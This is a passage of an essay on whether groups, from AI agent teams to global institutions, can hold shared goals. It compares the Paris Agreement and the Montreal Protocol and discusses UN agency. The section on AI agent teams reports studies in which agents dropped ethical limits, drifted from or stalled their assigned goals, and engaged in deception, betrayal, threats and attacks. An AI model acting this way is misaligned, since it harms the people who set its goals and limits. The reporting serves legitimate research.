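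The logic could help decide whom to blame. In some earlier logics, anything a group brings about is also attributed to every larger group that contains it, so the three movers and a sleeping neighbour would together have lifted the piano. Troquard avoids this by requiring every member to be involved in the help. He also allows a group to have a collective goal without being collectively aware of it. But at least one member must be trying to bring about the result, so the logic doesn't obviously cover an actor and critic that together pursue a reward neither seeks.

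### Experiments on teams of AI agents

Teams of language-model agents can pursue their assigned goal well while neglecting the limits on it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in business consulting and software development. The teams achieved the business goals better than single agents did but kept less closely to the standards of behaviour set for the models. Transcripts suggested that this happened because agents working on narrow parts of a task dropped ethical limits that applied to the whole, and because well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones.

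Dividing a task among agents may preserve its goal better than the limits on how it is done, because every part of the task serves the goal, but a limit may not belong to any one part. Suppose one agent writes a truthful advertisement for a cheap loan and another sets a high fee for late payment. Each agent has done its job honestly, but the advertisement and the fee together may mislead the customer.

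An agent can also put its own part of the task before the whole, which *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as a form of goal drift. For example, a fact-checking agent might keep sending a report back over minor points until the deadline has passed. Agents can pick up drift from each other too. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents in a stock-trading simulation had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models largely kept to this goal when pressured to abandon it. But when they continued from a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. One weak agent could therefore make stronger ones drift in a team whose agents hand work to one another.

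Teams can cooperate badly even when their members have nothing to gain from taking sides. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents built on several model families played games with a shared goal and no individual rewards. The researchers varied the identity labels that the agents saw and found that the labels made cooperation worse. They counted a group as factional only if agents treated others with the same label more favourably and their interactions also split into communities that matched the labels. Favouritism alone is not enough, since agents can favour their own kind while still working with everyone.

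Prompts can also improve coordination. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports that prompting agents to consider what the others might be thinking moved groups from disorder towards stable pursuit of a shared goal. It also concludes that a good team needs both a common objective and members who contribute different things.

The clearest example of a goal that nobody assigned comes from a simulation of W. Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, in which people decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't too crowded. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), LLM agents were told that there was a bar but not that they should want to go there. Most of them headed for it anyway. Crowding made agents more inclined to leave, but those inside the bar still chose to stay in 42.4 per cent of their actions, and attendance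 settled above the best level.

The agents' wish to go to the bar may have come from the human writing in the models' training data, where people generally go to bars because they want to. Individual agents had this wish, but there is no sign that the group aimed at overcrowding. Researchers could test whether the group had a goal of its own by enlarging the bar or removing some of the agents and applying the prediction test. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using this test on networks of language-model agents.

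Some simulated communities show more open conflict. *Human Values Matter* (2026) used a language model to read the logs of agents' interactions and identify seven kinds of behaviour, including betrayal, deception and power-seeking. The frequency of these behaviours correlated with the values in the community, sometimes in ways the researchers found counterintuitive. In one case, an agent threatened another to get its resources and attacked when the other agent refused.

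It is unclear whether such behaviour involves a real conflict of interest. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that language-model agents are "disinterested", meaning that they have nothing at stake. An agent can cooperate with a group or betray it only if it could do better for itself by acting against the group. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) finds that social simulations have given agents few objectives of their own. Even a simulation with 10,000 agents, as many as worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, gave them cooperative objectives. A harder test would give each agent its own score and let high scorers take computing time from the rest. Researchers could then compare how well a shared reward, a weighted sum, a setpoint and a negotiating procedure keep the team working towards its goal when an agent can gain by abandoning it.

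## Whether global institutions could share a goal

A developer can give a team of AI agents its goal, but nobody can do that for the world's governments. They have to agree on a goal themselves and then get one another to act on it. To pursue a goal as reliably as Britain pursues its inflation target, an international institution needs four things:

- a stated target
- a way to measure departures from it
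- a body able to act on those departures
- a rule for settling disputes about the target

A thermostat meets the first three requirements and doesn't need the fourth, because its parts have no goals of their own. Two environmental treaties meet the four requirements to very different degrees.

| | Paris Agreement (2015) | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Warming well below 2 °C, and if possible no more than 1.5 °C | Dates for phasing out listed chemicals |
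| Measurement | Global temperature and national emissions | Ozone levels, and each country's production and trade |
| Action | Each country chooses its own cuts | Every country must keep to a schedule, with trade bans and a fund behind it |
| Disputes | Members need consensus | A two-thirds vote can tighten the schedule for everyone |

### A temperature target and voluntary pledges

The World Meteorological Organization tracks how far the world is from the Paris target. Its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) put the average global temperature from January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C above that of 1850–1900. The Paris limits apply to averages over decades, so one hot year doesn't breach them. But the UN Environment Programme now considers a long-term average above 1.5 °C unavoidable.

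Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints UNEP's summary of how countries' pledges compare with the target. On the lowest path still open, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8 °C and return to 1.5 °C by 2100. That path requires emissions in 2035 to be 45 per cent below their 2025 level of 58.4 billion tonnes, but the new pledges, if all kept, would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent. Emissions in 2035 would then be 16 billion tonnes above that path, and 6 billion above a path that keeps warming below 2 °C.

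UNEP projects that warming would reach 2.6 °C by 2100 if countries kept their latest pledges and 2.8 °C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.6 °C and 2.7 °C respectively.

No institution has the power to close the gap. Each government writes its own pledge, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone. Governments can also leave, as the United States did in January 2026 (Inside Climate News, *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*). A country can also meet its pledge by setting an easy target. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) notes that countries on course to meet their pledges typically chose targets much weaker than what current trends would deliver anyway.

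Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. The target may still have had some effect, since emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 but by only 0.8 per cent a year since. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies work. Cheaper solar and wind power could also explain part of the slowdown.

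### The recovery of the ozone layer

The ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy it. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to halve their production of CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. Rich countries had to stop by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

Members may not trade in the listed chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose most of its suppliers and customers. Since 1991 rich countries have also paid into a fund that covers developing countries' extra costs. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and international donors helped pay to close the factories that made them.

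Monitoring has exposed cheating as well. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries had declared almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell sharply. A similar case might now be harder to detect. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing.

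Scientists define the ozone hole as the area where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units (Kovac, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing, but extreme weather*). That equals a layer of pure ozone 2.2 millimetres thick at ground level. The 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with a 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million (WMO, 2026).

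The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. The hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or roughly 10 to 20 per cent, if ozone-destroying chemicals had been as plentiful as at their peak in 2000. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

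### Why one treaty worked better

The obvious explanation is that governments' interests conflicted less over ozone. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports American government estimates from the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, or $3.6 trillion if every country did. Few countries could expect similar net gains from giving up coal and oil.

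Yet interests did conflict over ozone. Britain and France, whose chemical companies exported CFCs, at first resisted deep cuts. China and India stayed out until rich countries agreed to pay, and joined soon afterwards. The conflict was cheap to settle because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could earn money from the substitutes.

The two treaties also have different kinds of target. The Protocol sets duties that each country can carry out, for example by ordering factories to stop making CFCs, and that other countries can check. The Paris Agreement aims to limit the world's temperature, which no government controls. It leaves open how much each country should do, which is what governments disagree about most.

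It is hard to tell how much the trade bans and the fund contributed, because governments accept strict rules more readily when the rules cost them little. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 offers a partial test. It extends the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, which replaced CFCs and spare the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. Most of the world's countries have joined, so the design can work for a climate problem. But HFCs, like CFCs, have substitutes, so the amendment doesn't show whether the design would work where compliance is expensive.

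In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modeled international agreements to cut emissions. Countries in the model cut emissions very little without penalties, but when members put a small tariff on imports from non-members, most countries joined the agreement and made large cuts. The model assumes that members would impose the tariff, which in practice could start a trade war.

### Is the United Nations an agent?

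The United Nations can make contracts, employ people and sue. In 1949, after the assassination of its mediator in Jerusalem, the International Court of Justice advised that the UN could claim damages in its own right. These powers satisfy much of what Pettit looks for in a group agent. It is less clear whether the UN can form aims and act on them when its most powerful members disagree.

The Security Council, which has 15 members, makes decisions on war and sanctions. A resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, then demanded by 141 votes to 5 that Russia withdraw, but it cannot enforce such a demand.

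The veto can also keep a policy going, because sanctions with no end date last until the Council votes to lift them, and any permanent member can block that vote. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the Council's 1990 sanctions on Iraq, but the United States and Britain disagreed, and the trade embargo lasted until 2003. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions stayed in force, so the UN kept its target but lost one of its main ways of measuring departures from it.

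Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, denies that "the UN" or "Russia" is an agent. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who traces human cooperation to early hunters who had to work together or starve. When some people want to hunt hares and others antelopes, they combine their intentions by a rule such as majority voting. On Spiegel's account, the result is a norm for those people, not the intention of a separate agent.

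She adds that all of a group's members must at least want to belong to it. Conscripts are a problem for that condition, since an army can fight even when many of its soldiers would rather leave. Her account avoids adding an extra agent to the world, but predicting UN policy on Iraq in 1998 required knowing the Security Council's rules as well as what its members wanted.

The United Nations looks most like an agent when governments have delegated a task to it, as when its World Food Programme feeds refugees. On war and peace, it is more like a meeting place whose rules sometimes produce a policy.

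### Erskine on institutions that can be blamed

In *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* (2001), the political theorist Toni Erskine sets four conditions an institution must meet to have moral duties. It must have an identity that doesn't depend on who its present members are, a structure for making decisions, an identity over time, and a conception of itself as a unit. Most states qualify, and she later argued that the United Nations does too.

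Erskine separates being a moral agent from having the means to act. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force from about 2,500 to 270. The UN had no army and relied on governments for soldiers, so on her approach the governments that withheld troops share the blame.

Erskine argues that an institution's responsibility adds to that of its members and doesn't replace it, which would answer a critic who says that blaming the UN lets those governments avoid blame. She has also argued that when no institution can act, states able to help may have a duty to form a coalition that can. A veto therefore may not end states' duty to help, although a self-appointed coalition may serve its own interests.

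### Wendt on states as persons and a world state

The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt argues in *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004) that states really are agents with intentions. He is more tentative about whether they are also organisms or conscious. Colin Wight objected that only people act, and that a state is a structure that gives some of them special powers. Iver Neumann warned against reviving the idea of the state as an organism, an idea that had also worried Canguilhem.

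In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Wendt predicts that states will eventually form a larger agent, perhaps within 100 to 200 years. He argues that as weapons become more destructive, war becomes too damaging a way to settle disputes. People and states also struggle for recognition as equals, and those denied it have a reason to fight. He concludes that the only stable outcome is a common authority that recognises everyone and has a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised force. This authority might not need a single army or leader.

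Vaughn Shannon replied that this leaves too little room for choice, since leaders could see where events were heading and refuse to go along. Nuclear deterrence is another difficulty, because it may make states feel safe enough to stay separate. Even if Wendt is right, history would have an endpoint that nobody had aimed at. A world state might acquire goals once it existed, but its formation would not show that humanity had a goal beforehand.

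### A proposed framework for AI risk

In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He proposed this goal before any body existed to pursue it. Nobody has agreed what level of risk is acceptable, and AI risk has no standard unit like the Dobson unit for ozone. A scientific panel that the General Assembly created in 2025 can assess evidence but cannot restrain a company or a government.

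Ozone policy also began with a goal, when a 1985 convention committed governments to protecting the ozone layer without requiring any cuts. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. By then, scientists had reported the hole over Antarctica and chemical companies were working on substitutes. A framework for AI would face a harder conflict of interests from the start, because governments and companies expect large advantages from the systems it would restrain.

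### Stewart's proposal

In *Evolutionary Possibilities*, Stewart (2017) thinks institutions can make such conflicts disappear. He imagines a society whose members advance its goals by looking after themselves. This requires "consequence-capture", in which everyone receives enough of the benefits and harms that their actions bring to the society's goals. Companies with no concern for the environment would protect it because that was most profitable, and helping disadvantaged people could be more profitable than launching a popular breakfast cereal.

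Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country €40 and prevents €100 of damage worldwide, only €3 of it in that country. If it acts alone, it loses €37. If the other countries pay it €50, it gains €13 and they gain €47. The Montreal Protocol's fund works roughly this way, and its trade bans penalize countries that stay out.

Stewart takes as his model the body, whose cells know nothing of the person they form and follow only their own impulses. He argues that evolution has repeatedly produced societies of this kind by rewarding cooperation and restraining free riders, and that recent human societies are the exception. His comparison understates the conflict within bodies, such as cancer and selfish genes. It also depends on competition, because badly organised bodies and colonies die out and better ones replace them. There is only one global society, so no rival would replace it if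 its institutions were bad.

Someone also has to set the payments. Stewart recognizes this and requires that officials, too, should serve the society by serving themselves. But whoever designs the officials' rewards also needs a reason to design them well, so the same problem recurs. Stewart also says that his scheme would advance a society's goals "whatever they may be", which means it could serve conquest as efficiently as clean air.

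### The case for disagreement

Some philosophers doubt that humanity should have a single goal, even if institutions could make everyone serve it. Isaiah Berlin argued that real goods such as liberty and equality conflict, and that no single ranking of them is right for everyone. Chantal Mouffe holds that politics needs legitimate opponents, because people who cannot oppose a policy openly may come to treat its supporters as enemies. On either view, the kind of global consensus Heylighen predicted would be a loss if it came from silencing people.

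A world state could also dominate its people. Immanuel Kant wanted a federation of free states because he feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism". Good intentions would not remove this danger. In Pettit's view, people are dominated whenever someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does so. Dissidents, who can now flee from one state to another, would have nowhere to go. A mistake in the world state's goal would also affect everyone at once, and no other country would be left to show that a different policy worked better.

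However, people can dominate one another without any global goal. Small island states emit almost no greenhouse gases, yet rising seas threaten them because of larger countries' emissions. In *Superorganism*, Corning (2023) argues that humanity's increasingly shared fate calls for a new social contract and collective self-government. But people who all have a stake in avoiding disaster can still have different aims in life.

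The Montreal Protocol suggests that governments can share a goal without having the same aims overall. Communist and capitalist governments agreed to stop making chemicals that damage the ozone layer without agreeing on what an economy is for. A goal this narrow doesn't require governments to settle most of their disagreements, but enforcing one may still take considerable power. Inspectors looking for dangerous AI projects, for example, might need access to data centres that governments use for defence.

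The rule for revising a target then protects those who disagree with the target. One country could use the Security Council's rules to keep the sanctions on Iraq in place against the wishes of most of the others. Under the Montreal Protocol, no single country can block a change to the schedule, and a member that objects to the result can leave after giving a year's notice.
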